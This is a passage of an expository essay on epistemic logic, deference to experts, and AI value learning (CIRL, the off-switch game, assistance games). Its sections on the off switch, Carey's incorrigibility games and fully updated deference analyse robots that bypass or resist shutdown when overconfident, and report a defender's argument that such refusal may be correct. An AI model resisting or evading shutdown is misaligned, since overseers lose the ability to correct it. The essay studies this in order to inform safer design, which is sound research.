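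Conversely, if any one of the theorem's conditions fails, the agent would do better with less information in some decision, so positive introspection is needed too. Suppose three states, a, b and c, are equally likely. In a and c the agent can rule out nothing, while in b it rules out a. A bet loses 2 in a or b and gains 3 in c. The agent declines the bet in a and c, but in b, having ruled out a, it accepts and loses 2.

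The agents in these examples take their information at face value. Geanakoplos points out that if they were aware of their errors, they would refine what they know into a partition. A designer who can list what an agent will notice in each state can predict the loss, even though the agent can't.

### Knowing without being able to tell

Geanakoplos treats the failures as errors in processing information. Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that someone who reasons perfectly but has ordinary eyesight will also know some things without knowing that she knows them. He is arguing against the KK principle, which says that anyone who knows p also knows that she knows it. His argument doesn't rely on people who have never asked themselves whether they know something. More careful versions of the principle already allow for such people, because they require only that someone who knows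 p is in a position to know that she knows it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* explains.

Suppose you are looking across a room at a clock that has an hour hand but no numerals or marks. The hand can point to any of 720 positions, one for each minute in twelve hours, and you can place it to within five minutes. When it points to 4:00, the most you know is that the time is between 3:55 and 4:05. When it points to 4:01, the most you know is that the time is between 3:56 and 4:06. So 4:00 is the only position at which you know that the time is between 3:55 and 4:05.

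For all you know, though, the hand is at any of eleven positions. Williamson takes your evidence to be everything you know, and he measures the probability of a claim on your evidence by conditioning some prior probabilities on it. If the positions start out equally likely, the probability that the hand is at exactly 4:00 is 1/11. That is also the probability that you know the time is between 3:55 and 4:05, although you do know it, and on your evidence the claim itself has probability 1. With a margin of h positions on each side, the probability that you know is

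$$\frac{1}{2h+1}$$

If the hand has a position for every second and your eyesight is no sharper, h is 300 and the probability is 1/601. Williamson calls this improbable knowing. You could even know that the probability is this low, know that you know it, and so on.

A stricter standard for knowledge makes it even less probable that you know. If you think a glance at the clock only lets you know the time to within ten minutes, the margin doubles and the probability falls from 1/11 to 1/21. A more promising objection is that nobody knows exactly how wide their own margin is. Williamson replies that if your margin is as likely to be narrower than its actual width as wider, the probability that you know is still at most one half and may be close to zero.

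Williamson considers a Hamlet who ought to act if he knows p and not otherwise. Hamlet does know p, but it is almost certain on his evidence that he doesn't. Williamson concludes that it is rational for Hamlet to act, and that if he holds back he has a good excuse but no justification. This conclusion is of little use to Hamlet, because it depends on whether he knows p, and his evidence misleads him about that. Williamson accepts this, and doesn't expect a theory of knowledge to keep rational agents out of bad predicaments.

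If he is right, looking can also leave an observer worse off. His simplest model has three positions in a row, x, y and z, and an observer who can't tell neighbours apart. At x she can't rule out y, at z she can't rule out y, and at y she can't rule out any of the three. Suppose the positions are equally likely and a bet gains 3 at y and loses 2 at x or z. At x and z she expects (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5, so she accepts. At y she expects (3 − 2 − 2)/3 ≈ −0.33, so she declines. She therefore takes the bet only where it loses, and averages −1.33 across the three positions. Without looking, she would have declined and got 0.

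Positive introspection fails in this model, so Geanakoplos's theorem guarantees that a bet of this kind exists. Anyone who finds it absurd that a careful observer should pay not to look has a reason either to reject the model or to deny that she should bet on the probabilities it gives her.

### Defending the KK principle

One way to resist Williamson's argument is to question how he describes the observation. *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* objects that the argument needs non-standard assumptions about what looks like a standard case of observational error. On a textbook treatment, a reading can differ from the truth by a limited amount, and you centre your interval of possible times on the reading. If the hand looks to be at 4:03 and such impressions are never more than five minutes out, you know that the time is between 3:58 and 4:08. You also know how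 the hand looks to you, so you know that you know it. The possible readings form a partition, and both kinds of introspection hold. In Williamson's clock example, the interval is instead centred on the hand's true position, which you can't see exactly.

Williamson has a richer model that partly addresses this. It separates the hand's real position from its apparent one, and assumes that you know the apparent position exactly. But he also assumes that you know less about the real position the further it is from the apparent one. If the hand is at 4:00 and looks to be at 4:03, you know only that the time is within eight minutes of 4:03, the usual five plus the three-minute error. You still believe that it is between 3:58 and 4:08. That belief is true and blameless, but on his account it isn't knowledge. You would know that the time is in that interval only if the hand really were at 4:03, and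 even then the probability on your evidence that you knew it would be 1/11, as before.

The disagreement is therefore about whether an accurate impression gives you more knowledge than an inaccurate one when both are within the normal range of error. A defender of KK can say that it doesn't. The formal tools are compatible with either view. *Knowledge from Probability (2021)* sets out a single account of evidence and belief, then offers two definitions of knowledge, one for those who keep KK, as the philosopher Robert Stalnaker does, and one for those who follow Williamson.

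In *Transparency and the KK Principle*, Das and Salow defend KK, the principle that anyone who knows p is in a position to know that she knows it. Their defense rests on an account of how people learn about their own minds. On this account, you find out whether you believe that it is raining by thinking about the weather, not about yourself. They argue that this supports KK even if knowing depends on the reliability of a person's methods and not on reasons she could give. They may well be right, but their account doesn't give an agent a way to check whether it really knows something. An electrician who wrongly believes that a circuit is dead can go through the same steps and conclude that she knows it is dead.

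The philosopher Kevin Dorst gives another argument for KK. Suppose you know that it is raining but can't rule out that you don't know it. It is raining in every world you can't rule out, including the ones where you don't know it. So you seem to know that if you don't know that it is raining, it is raining. Dorst considers such conditionals abominable and argues that denying KK leads to them. Hewson and Kirkpatrick reply in the journal *Mind* that whether anyone knows such conditionals depends heavily on which theory of "if" is correct, and that they are a problem for both sides of the dispute.

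### Right for the wrong reason

More often, people lack knowledge because they are right for the wrong reason. In *Statistical learning does not always entail knowledge*, Díaz-Pachón, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) apply this familiar point to statistical algorithms, starting from the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In their terms, an agent learns about a proposition p if data raise its probability for p when p is true, or lower it when p is false. Learning is full when that probability reaches 1 if p is true, or 0 if p is false. Knowledge also requires the agent's beliefs about which possible world is actual to become more accurate.

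Suppose the electrician is certain that the circuit is dead because somebody switched it off, when a fuse has blown instead. She has fully learned that it is dead, but she doesn't know it in this sense, and she will be surprised when flipping the switch does nothing. If she only measures the voltage, more measurements won't correct her, because the voltage is zero either way. Díaz-Pachón and colleagues show that when an algorithm extracts too few features from its data, it can never acquire full knowledge, though in some cases it can still learn fully.

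The claim in Díaz-Pachón and colleagues' title follows almost directly from the definitions. The results about features are more informative, but they depend on a demanding idea of justification. Most people would say that a good voltmeter lets an electrician know that the circuit is dead, whatever she thinks caused it. Díaz-Pachón and colleagues also distinguish learning about p from learning what somebody else has learned about p, and argue that the second isn't true knowledge acquisition. They have in mind algorithms that repeat human beliefs, but if the argument were applied to people, it would rule out much of what we ordinarily think we know from others.

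### Deferring to an expert who is unsure of herself

We can ask when it makes sense to rely on someone else's credences without settling what knowledge is. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) gives an exact answer for the harder case in which that person doubts their own authority.

Suppose the expert on a circuit is whoever worked on it last. Everyone knows that this was Ana if the circuit is dead and Ben if it is live, but neither remembers for certain who it was. Ana's credence that the circuit is dead is 0.9, Ben's is 0.2, and yours is 0.5. The story is invented, but the numbers are from an example by Dorst and colleagues. They would call Ana modest, because she is only 90% sure that she is the expert.

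Under Reflection, the best-known rule for deference, you should adopt the expert's credences once you learn what they are. You can't do that here, because if you learn that the expert's credence is 0.9, you learn that the expert is Ana, and you should then be certain that the circuit is dead. The same problem arises for any expert who might be modest. Under New Reflection, a weaker rule, you should adopt the credence the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. Ana would then also be certain that the circuit is dead, so this rule gives the right credence.

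But you still satisfy New Reflection if you swap the numbers, so that Ana gives 0.2 to the circuit being dead and Ben gives 0.8. Now the expert always leans the wrong way. If you have to bet 1 on whether the circuit is dead or live, you are sure to lose by leaving the choice to the expert, while you would break even on average by choosing for yourself. So deference must involve more than satisfying New Reflection.

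Dorst and colleagues propose that you defer to an expert when you would rather have any decision made with her credences than with your own. They call this condition Value. Write E<sub>π</sub> for an expectation by your own credences π, and let S be the plan of doing whatever the expert's credences recommend, whoever the expert turns out to be. Then for every set of options and every option O in it,

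$$E_\pi(S)\ge E_\pi(O)$$

With the original numbers, the expert always wins the bet on the circuit. The expert, whether Ana or Ben, is also closer to the truth than you are, so you would want them to make any decision that depends on the circuit.

Checking every possible decision is impractical, so Dorst and colleagues look for an equivalent condition on credences. Dorst had earlier conjectured that it was enough to trust the expert about propositions. This means that if you learn that her credence in q is at least t, your own should be at least t too, and the same goes for credences conditional on some other proposition. The conjecture was false. The counterexample has three worlds and three candidates for the expert, and you trust the expert about every proposition. One option pays 29, −3 or −13, depending on the world. It is worth taking by every candidate's credences, but by your own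 credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27 in the three worlds, it loses 0.26 on average.

The condition that does work covers estimates of any quantity X, including the payoff of a bet:

$$E_\pi\big(X\mid E(X)\ge t\big)\ge t$$

Here E(X) is the expert's estimate of X, whatever it is. If you learn that her estimate is t or more, your own estimate should be at least t too. Dorst and colleagues call this Total Trust and prove that it is equivalent to Value. They also prove that it is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours by every reasonable measure. The second result requires a wide range of measures, because if you use only the squared-error penalty for propositions, like the one that scored the electrician's 0.95 earlier, you can expect the expert to be more accurate without having Total Trust in her.

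A further theorem identifies which experts deserve this trust. If you think someone might be the expert, her credences must be an average of two kinds of opinion: what she would think if she learned that she was the expert, and what the other people she thinks might be the expert actually think. The average can put all its weight on one kind. Your own credences must then be an average of the credences of everyone you think might be the expert.

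We can check this for the circuit. If Ana learned that she was the expert, her credence would rise to 1, and her current 0.9 lies between that and Ben's 0.2. If Ben learned that he was the expert, his credence would fall to 0, and his current 0.2 lies between that and Ana's 0.9. Your 0.5 lies between 0.2 and 0.9, so you should defer. With the numbers swapped, Ana's credence would have to lie between 1 and Ben's 0.8, but it is 0.2. So an expert may doubt herself, as long as her doubts about being the expert only move her credence towards those of the other candidates.

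The theorem generalises Geanakoplos's result about harmless information. He considered agents who all start from the same prior probabilities and condition them on whatever they can't rule out, while Dorst and colleagues also allow uncertainty about what the evidence supports. Their condition still requires a form of positive introspection. If the expert is certain of something, she must be certain that the expert is certain of it. Williamson's observer doesn't meet this requirement. At x she is certain that the hand isn't at z, but for all she knows it is at y, where she wouldn't be certain that it isn't at z. So before she looks, she shouldn't agree to base every decision on her later credences. In particular, she shouldn't use them to decide on the bet that she took only when it would lose.

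These theorems are about deferring to someone on every question, but few real experts warrant that. You might trust a weather forecaster about rain but not about whether to throw out your old bananas. Dorst and colleagues extend their definitions to deference on a single question, and conjecture that Total Trust and Value are still equivalent in that case. They also show that it can be right to let an expert make every decision that depends on one question without adopting her exact credences about it, even when she has no doubt about her own authority.

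## Value learning that assumes the human knows the reward

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the method Armstrong criticised, a robot relies on the human as the expert on what she wants. Unlike Ana and Ben, who could each doubt that they were the expert on the circuit, the human in CIRL has no such doubt, because she sees her reward function before play begins.

### How the game works

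A CIRL game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and probabilities for which state comes next. The game starts with an initial state and a reward parameter θ drawn from a distribution that both players know. Only the human observes θ. At every step, both players see the current state, act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. A solution is a pair of policies that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards. Both policies can depend on the states and actions so far, and the human's can also depend on θ.

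CIRL assumes that the human knows the reward because they observe θ, and this also makes the game much easier to solve. When two cooperating players both have private information, finding their best policies is in general extremely hard, because the planner has to allow for everything each of them might have seen. In CIRL the only private information is θ, which never changes. So we can imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players see, tells the robot what to do, and gives the human a rule of the form "if θ is this, do that". The coordinator's problem has only one hidden state for each pair of a world state and a value of θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's credences about θ.

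The robot can therefore discard the transcript after updating on it, which is safe if its model of the speaker is correct. If it later has reason to doubt that model, it will no longer have the evidence behind its updated beliefs.

Because the players share a reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot. In an example from the same paper, she makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52 and she is working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. If she does that here, a robot that expects her to act as if alone, and that started with every value of θ equally likely, will estimate θ at about 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, and the robot takes this as a sign that θ is near the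 middle, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. To do this she has to know that her θ is close to one half, and a vague sense of her preferences would not be enough.

### The money conversation in numbers

The conversation about money shows how the assumption can cause problems. The figures are invented for illustration. As before, the human wants money for its own sake under Narrow and what money usually brings under Broad. Both robots below start with a credence of 0.1 in Narrow.

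A trusting robot assumes that she knows θ and reports it almost perfectly. It expects her to say "money" with probability 0.99 under Narrow and 0.01 under Broad, and it counts her "yes" as a second, independent report with the same probabilities. Its odds on Narrow become 1/9 × 99 × 99 = 1089 to 1, which is a credence of about 0.999.

A wary robot agrees that under Narrow the person would say "money" with probability 0.99, but thinks someone with broad wants would also say it with probability 0.8, because it is a handy word. The robot ignores the "yes", since anyone who gave the first answer would stand by it. Its odds on Narrow become 1/9 × 0.99/0.8, or about 0.14 to 1, which is a credence of only 0.12.

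Suppose the right act is worth 10, the wrong one −100, doing nothing 0, and each question costs 1.

| | Trusting robot | Wary robot |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in Narrow | 0.999 | 0.12 |
| Expected value of maximising money | 9.9 | −86.7 |
| Expected value of serving broad wants | −99.9 | −3.3 |
| Expected value of doing nothing | 0 | 0 |

The trusting robot maximises money. It stops asking questions because even one that revealed θ for certain would raise its expected value by only 0.1, less than it would lose by asking. If the wary robot's credences are the reasonable ones, the trusting robot's decision has an expected value of −86.7.

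Without another question, the wary robot would do nothing. But it can ask her Armstrong's hypothetical about being rich but despised and unable to buy anything. Suppose she would reject this scenario with probability 0.05 under Narrow and 0.95 under Broad. If she rejects it, the robot's credence in Narrow falls to 0.007, and serving her broad wants becomes worth 9.2. If she doesn't reject it, that credence rises to 0.72, which leaves the robot too uncertain to choose either act. Asking is therefore worth 7.7 on average, or 6.7 after subtracting the penalty for asking.

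The trusting robot would gain nothing by asking the same question, even if it were free, because a rejection would lower its credence in Narrow only to 0.98 and it would go on maximising money. She would have to reject four such scenarios before it switched to pursuing her broad wants.

Most of this difference comes from how the trusting robot treats the word "yes". If it had taken "money" and "yes" together as one report, its odds would have been 11 to 1, as in the earlier version of the example, and with the numbers used here it would have asked the hypothetical question. Counting the "yes" as independent makes sense if the only danger is a slip of the tongue, because a person seldom makes the same slip twice, but not if she uses one word for several things, since she will use it the same way next time.

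A designer could assume that the human knows θ and still allow that she is bad at putting it into words, and a robot built that way would ask more questions. The assumption contributes to the problem by making a speaker model that treats her words as reliable seem natural.

The wary robot's advantage also depends on the human answering reliably, and her answers are least reliable about strange scenarios like this one. If she gave the misleading reply more than about 37% of the time under either hypothesis, the question would no longer be worth asking.

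### Robots with the wrong model of the human

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when the robot's model of the human doesn't match her. They made the test feasible by again relying on the human's knowledge of θ. Because she knows θ and the planner knows how the robot would respond, the planner can calculate her best action for each θ directly instead of searching through every rule she might follow. In a small cooking game with three possible recipes, this cut the solving time from about 395 seconds to 0.11.

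In the game, human and robot add ingredients in turn, and both score only if they finish the recipe the human has in mind. Some simulated humans taught, choosing ingredients that would tell the robot which recipe they wanted, and others cooked as if alone. Half of each kind always chose the best action by their own lights. The rest were Boltzmann-rational, which means that they chose better actions more often but sometimes chose worse ones. Malik and colleagues trained a robot for each kind of human and then paired every robot with every human. With three ingredients and four recipes, the pairs made the right dish in these proportions:

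| Actual human | Robot expects teaching, no errors | Robot expects teaching, some errors | Robot expects solo cooking, no errors | Robot expects solo cooking, some errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, no errors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Teaches, some errors | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Cooks as if alone, no errors | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Cooks as if alone, some errors | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

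The results vary far more with the human's behavior (the rows) than with the robot's model of her (the columns). A human who teaches nearly always gets her dish, even from most of the robots that misjudge her. One who cooks as if alone and makes errors gets it less than half the time, even when the robot's model of her is exactly right. Malik and colleagues conclude that teaching makes the pair robust to human error.

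But every human in the table knows which recipe she wants and errs only in how she pursues it. The twelve people in a preliminary study also knew their aim, because the experimenters told them which recipe to make. They did clearly better with the robot that expected teaching, but only when there were five possible recipes. These 2018 results are good evidence that it helps to have a human who teaches, but they don't show what happens when the human has no settled aim to teach.

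### The off switch

A robot that has stopped asking questions might still be safe if the human could turn it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studied whether a robot would let her do so. The robot is considering an action whose utility to the human is U. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or announce the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. The game again assumes that the human knows U and the robot does not, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) states.

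A rational human blocks the action exactly when U is negative, so waiting earns the robot U when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The advantage of waiting over its next best option is

$$\Delta=E[\max(U,0)]-\max(E[U],0)$$

This is never negative, and it is strictly positive if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem, with her decision as the free information.

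If the trusting robot plans to maximise money, and the human makes the wrong decision about the plan with probability e under either hypothesis, acting at once is worth 9.90 to the robot. Waiting is worth 9.99(1 − e) − 0.09e, which is better only if e is below about 0.009. The robot already assumed that she misreports what she wants 1% of the time. If it assumes the same error rate for the switch, it will bypass her, because it thinks she is almost infallible but considers itself even less likely to be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if she is perfectly rational.

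The wary robot could propose to serve her broad wants and wait for her decision. At its credence of 0.12 in Narrow, this is better than doing nothing as long as she decides wrongly less than about 42% of the time. So its doubt about θ gives it a much stronger reason to defer. But it has that doubt because it puts little trust in what she says about θ, and if it trusts her use of the switch equally little, the reason to defer disappears.

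For a robot whose credences about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put the two effects in one formula:

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here π(U) is the probability that she lets an action of utility U go ahead, and π′ is its slope, which is large when her decisions respond strongly to U. C is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with her good sense. The second is the utility her interventions would lose if they were random. If the slope is on average zero or negative, the robot never has a positive incentive to wait. In the paper's example, a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler a big red off switch.

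A model of a fallible human therefore has to specify where she fails. She may be bad at describing what she wants but still able to recognise a ruinous plan, and a robot that models her this way will keep asking what she wants and keep deferring to her. If she can do neither well, modelling her as fallible still keeps the robot from becoming certain too early, but it gives the robot little reason to obey her.

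In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Adding more uncertainty made it more inclined to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't avoid the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible.

### When the robot misreads θ

These results assume that the robot's credences about θ are correct given its evidence. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built a series of small games where this assumption fails. In each, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the human knows which. The robot can take a safe path worth 1, or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. Its designers have given it the correct formula with probability 0.9 and made a sign error with probability 0.1, in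 which case it computes 2 + 52θ. The robot doesn't know that an error is possible.

The faulty formula makes the risky path look better to the robot whatever θ is, so the human's recommendation can't change its choice. In the 5% of cases where the formula is faulty and θ is 1, she loses 50, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative however she plays.

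Adding an off switch that the robot may choose to obey changes nothing, because the faulty robot sees no reason to obey. If the designers hard-code obedience to the switch, the human can first order the robot to take the safe path and then order it to shut down. A working robot takes the safe path and earns 1. A faulty robot takes the risky path and shuts down when it reaches the point where the switch operates, earning 0. The expected value is 0.9.

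This protection fails if the faulty robot can go around that point, and the loss is again 2.5. Carey tries two repairs. The first, a large reward for shutting down, achieves nothing because it makes working robots shut down as well as faulty ones. The second, a reward equal to what the robot would have earned by carrying on, is enough if going around the switch slightly reduces the robot's reward, but not if it increases that reward even a little.

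The human in these games knows θ and gives good advice. The failure comes entirely from the robot, which treats an incorrect formula as known and breaks Cromwell's rule by giving the correct one a probability of zero. The games show that a robot can lose its incentive to obey in exactly the case for which people want an off switch. They don't show how likely this is, because Carey chose the error rate and the size of the loss. Carey suggests looking for designs that need less of the system to be correct, such as one small, verified module that works even when the rest is wrong.

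### Fully updated deference

Even with no programming error, uncertainty about θ may give only temporary protection. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in their conclusion that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn about U from those sources, and then decide for itself.

Alignment researchers call the general version of this objection the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose a robot is unsure which of three utility functions is the true one, and believes that people act fairly well on whichever it is. If it acts now on its average guess, it expects to achieve a value of 4 (the values here are invented). If it lets people switch it off and act for themselves, it expects them to achieve 6. If it stays on, watches people until it has worked out which function is true,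 and then acts with its greater abilities, it expects to achieve 9. It prefers being switched off to acting now, but it prefers learning first to both, so it will resist being switched off today. Once it has learned everything it can from people, their wish to stop it gives it no new information, and it has no more reason to defer than a robot with a fixed goal.

If designers make the robot believe that it can't learn any more about the true reward function by watching people, then it also can't learn anything from seeing them reach for the off switch. A robot that can never resolve its uncertainty acts on the average of the candidate reward functions, which amounts to a fixed goal.

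Defenders of the approach reply that the robot's refusal may be correct. If the true utility function was among its candidates and it has learned properly, people would be worse off by their own standards if they switched it off. Its refusal is harmful only if its beliefs are wrong, perhaps because its prior excluded the truth, or because developers selected systems for getting things done rather than for having accurate beliefs. On this view, the objection restates the difficulty of giving a machine a good prior and keeping its beliefs accurate.

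The reply is sound within its limits, but it doesn't cover the case where the prior is wrong, and many critics want an off switch precisely because they don't expect anyone to get the prior right. It also requires more than a prior that includes the truth. The trusting robot started with a credence of 0.9 in Broad. If Broad was true, its prior favoured the truth, yet two words were enough to make it ignore any further objection she was likely to raise, because its speaker model was wrong. A better defence of uncertainty is that the robot may be a long way from full updating and will defer while it still has a lot to learn. That depends on the robot not concluding too early that it has finished learning, and assuming a knowledgeable human makes that mistake more likely.

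### Assistance games in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually call these models assistance games. The models have become much larger and their theory more precise, but recent work still assumes that the human knows the objective.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the recent examples. Its assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. Here θ is a complete block-by-block plan of the house, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next action from what has happened so far, then uses those predictions to search through possible sequences of moves. With a simulated human, it built about a quarter of the house and cut the number of building actions the human took from 245 to 179.

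Real people also used significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone, and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5. They gave 1.7 to an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper and 4.0 to the expert. Participants were impressed by how the first assistant learned from corrections. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove the others.

Laidlaw and colleagues found that models that assumed people pursue their reward almost optimally predicted real players badly, while a model that combined imitation of recorded players with planning did much better. But in the sessions they recorded to train that model, the players saw the house as a transparent blueprint laid over the game. In the later study, each participant built the same house five times, the first time partly to become familiar with it. This is a sensible way to test whether an assistant can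 discover a plan that someone already has, but nobody in the experiment had to work out what sort of house they wanted. Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how to train chatbots in this way. A language model would play a user who has been given a written task, and so would again have a goal before the first message, and another would judge whether the task is complete.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study how a robot should interpret a single action, and they also specify that the human knows the objective. In their example, two blocks are already stacked, and the human and robot will each add one more. A squat shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

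Suppose she wants the squat shape and puts her block at the side. A robot that expects her to act as if alone reasons that she would certainly do this for the squat shape, and would do it half the time for the tall one. If its credence in the squat shape was b, it becomes

$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

When b is below 1/3, this stays below one half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she puts her block on top, the robot puts its block at the side and still completes the tall shape. She therefore cannot get what she wants, even though she knows exactly what it is and acts perfectly.

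Their remedy is a robot that expects her to choose her action with its reaction in mind. If she wanted the tall shape, she would do better to put her block on top, because only the tall shape calls for that and the robot would be unlikely to misread it. So when she puts the block at the side, the robot concludes that she wants the squat shape. In the limit where she is perfectly rational, its credence in the squat shape rises to 1 from any starting value above 0. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution whenever each goal has its own signal and signalling does not reduce her reward.

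They argue that such a robot responds better to a human's cues whether or not its model of her is accurate. That is plausible if she has decided what she wants. But if she hasn't, and puts her block at the side just to see how it looks, she gives the same signal as someone who has decided. The robot then becomes certain of a goal she never had, much as the trusting robot did on hearing "money".

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes a different part of CIRL by allowing θ to change from round to round. The human observes the current θ at the start of each round, and the assistant sees only her action and then the reward. The paper gives efficient learning methods for both players. Over many rounds, the average reward from these methods is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would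 have earned. The paper also proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction.

Seeing the reward after every round lets the assistant notice mistakes as it goes, whereas the money-maximising robot could notice them only after doing the damage. But the guarantee holds only if the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what the players can learn when preferences may depend on earlier rounds. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a person who forms a preference because the assistant asked her about it, even if she knows that preference perfectly from then on.

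## Value learning in which the human does not know the reward

In the assistance games described so far, the human sees θ before she has to act on it. In other models she has something weaker, such as a sense of how good an outcome was after it happens, or sound judgment only in familiar situations. In Armstrong's approach, she has just a collection of partial models, and the AI constructs the reward from them.

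### A person who learns by trying

Someone organising her desk may try several layouts to find out which one suits her. A robot that assumes she already knows will mistake each trial for a preference. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem using a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of trial and error. The bandit is a row of slot-machine arms, each with its own average payoff, and here θ describes the payoffs. In every round the human asks for an arm. The robot sees her request but may pull a different arm. She then sees which arm it pulled and the resulting reward, which the robot never sees.

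At the start, the human knows no more about θ than the robot does. But she gets direct and accurate feedback, which the robot has to infer from her requests. Chan and colleagues measure success by regret, which is how much less reward the pair gets on average than it would by always pulling the best arm.

For comparison, they first consider a human who does know θ and asks for the best arm more often than any other, with each request independent of the rest. The robot can simply pull whichever arm she has asked for most. Its total expected regret, however long the game lasts, is then at most

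$$\sum_{i\ne j^*}\frac{\mu^*-\mu_i}{\left(\sqrt{f_{j^*}}-\sqrt{f_i}\right)^2}$$

Here μᵢ is the average payoff of arm i, fᵢ is the share of her requests that go to it, and the star marks the best arm. If there are two arms, the better one has an average payoff 0.2 higher, and she asks for it 90% of the time, the bound is 0.5, so even over an endless game the pair loses no more than it would from 2.5 pulls of the worse arm. Nobody who has to learn θ can match this, because in an ordinary bandit every strategy's regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds for some values of θ.

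Pulling the arm the human has asked for most also works in the long run when she is still learning, as long as she asks for the best arm most often. But she may not. Suppose one arm always pays 0.5, which she knows, and the other pays 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, which she doesn't know. She tries the second arm once, then always asks for the arm with the better average so far. The robot pulls the arm she has asked for most and breaks ties by following her latest request.

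With probability 0.2, the first try gives no reward. In the second round she asks for the safe arm and the robot pulls it, so she learns nothing about the other arm, and its average stays at 0. They never try that arm again, and from then on they lose an average of 0.3 per round. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot that copies the most frequent request of such a greedy learner can stay wrong forever.

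She would have got stuck in the same way on her own, so the robot's mistake was to treat her requests as confirmation. If it believes that she knows θ and asks for the better arm 95% of the time, each request for the safe arm multiplies its odds that the safe arm is better by 19. Ten requests multiply them by about six trillion. But all ten follow from one unlucky pull, so they carry no more information than the first. The trusting robot made the same error when it counted "yes" as a second, independent report.

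The robot can fix this by doing some of the exploring. It pulls every arm from time to time, less and less often but without ever stopping, and otherwise pulls the arm she has requested most. If she asks most often for the arm with the best average so far, the average regret per round shrinks to zero. In the example, she would keep seeing rewards from the second arm and would start to ask for it.

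Learning this way is much safer with slot machines than with lives. A bad pull loses one round's reward, and the guarantee holds only if the robot keeps making bad pulls indefinitely. With lives, the robot would have to make someone rich and despised to find out whether she liked it.

### Bad learners who are easy to help

A person who learns well alone isn't always the easiest to help. One simple strategy is to ask for the same arm again if it has just paid 1, and for a different one if it has just paid 0. A person who follows it alone, with two arms that pay with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4, will spend a quarter of her time on the worse arm, however long she plays. But if a robot chooses the arms after hearing her requests, it can infer the last reward exactly from each request. The robot can therefore follow whatever strategy it would have used if it saw the rewards itself, and Chan and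 colleagues prove that the pair can then do as well as an optimal learner. They also prove a limit that applies to every human strategy. For the robot to find the best of four arms nine times out of ten, for example, the person's requests must carry at least 0.8 bits of information about which arm is best.

They tested these ideas in simulations with four arms, 50 rounds and randomly drawn payoff probabilities. For each of several human strategies, they trained a neural network to assist a person using that strategy, then paired the networks with other strategies. The figures below show how much the robot changed the total reward compared with no assistance.

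| How the human chooses | Robot has the right model of her | Robot thinks she knows θ and sometimes slips |
|---|---|---|
| Best arm so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, shifts after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that might turn out to be very good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Close to optimal | −0.71 | −1.50 |

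When the human knew θ and made random mistakes, the robot in the last column added 1.46, but with learners it did harm in four cases out of five. The robots in the middle column helped everyone except the near-optimal learner, who needed no help and lost a little because the training was imperfect. The learner who shifts after a loss gained the most and ended with a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy.

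In a separate test, a robot watched the human make only five choices and then estimated the payoffs. For three of the five kinds of learner, a robot that assumed the human knew θ gave the true payoffs a lower probability density after watching than before.

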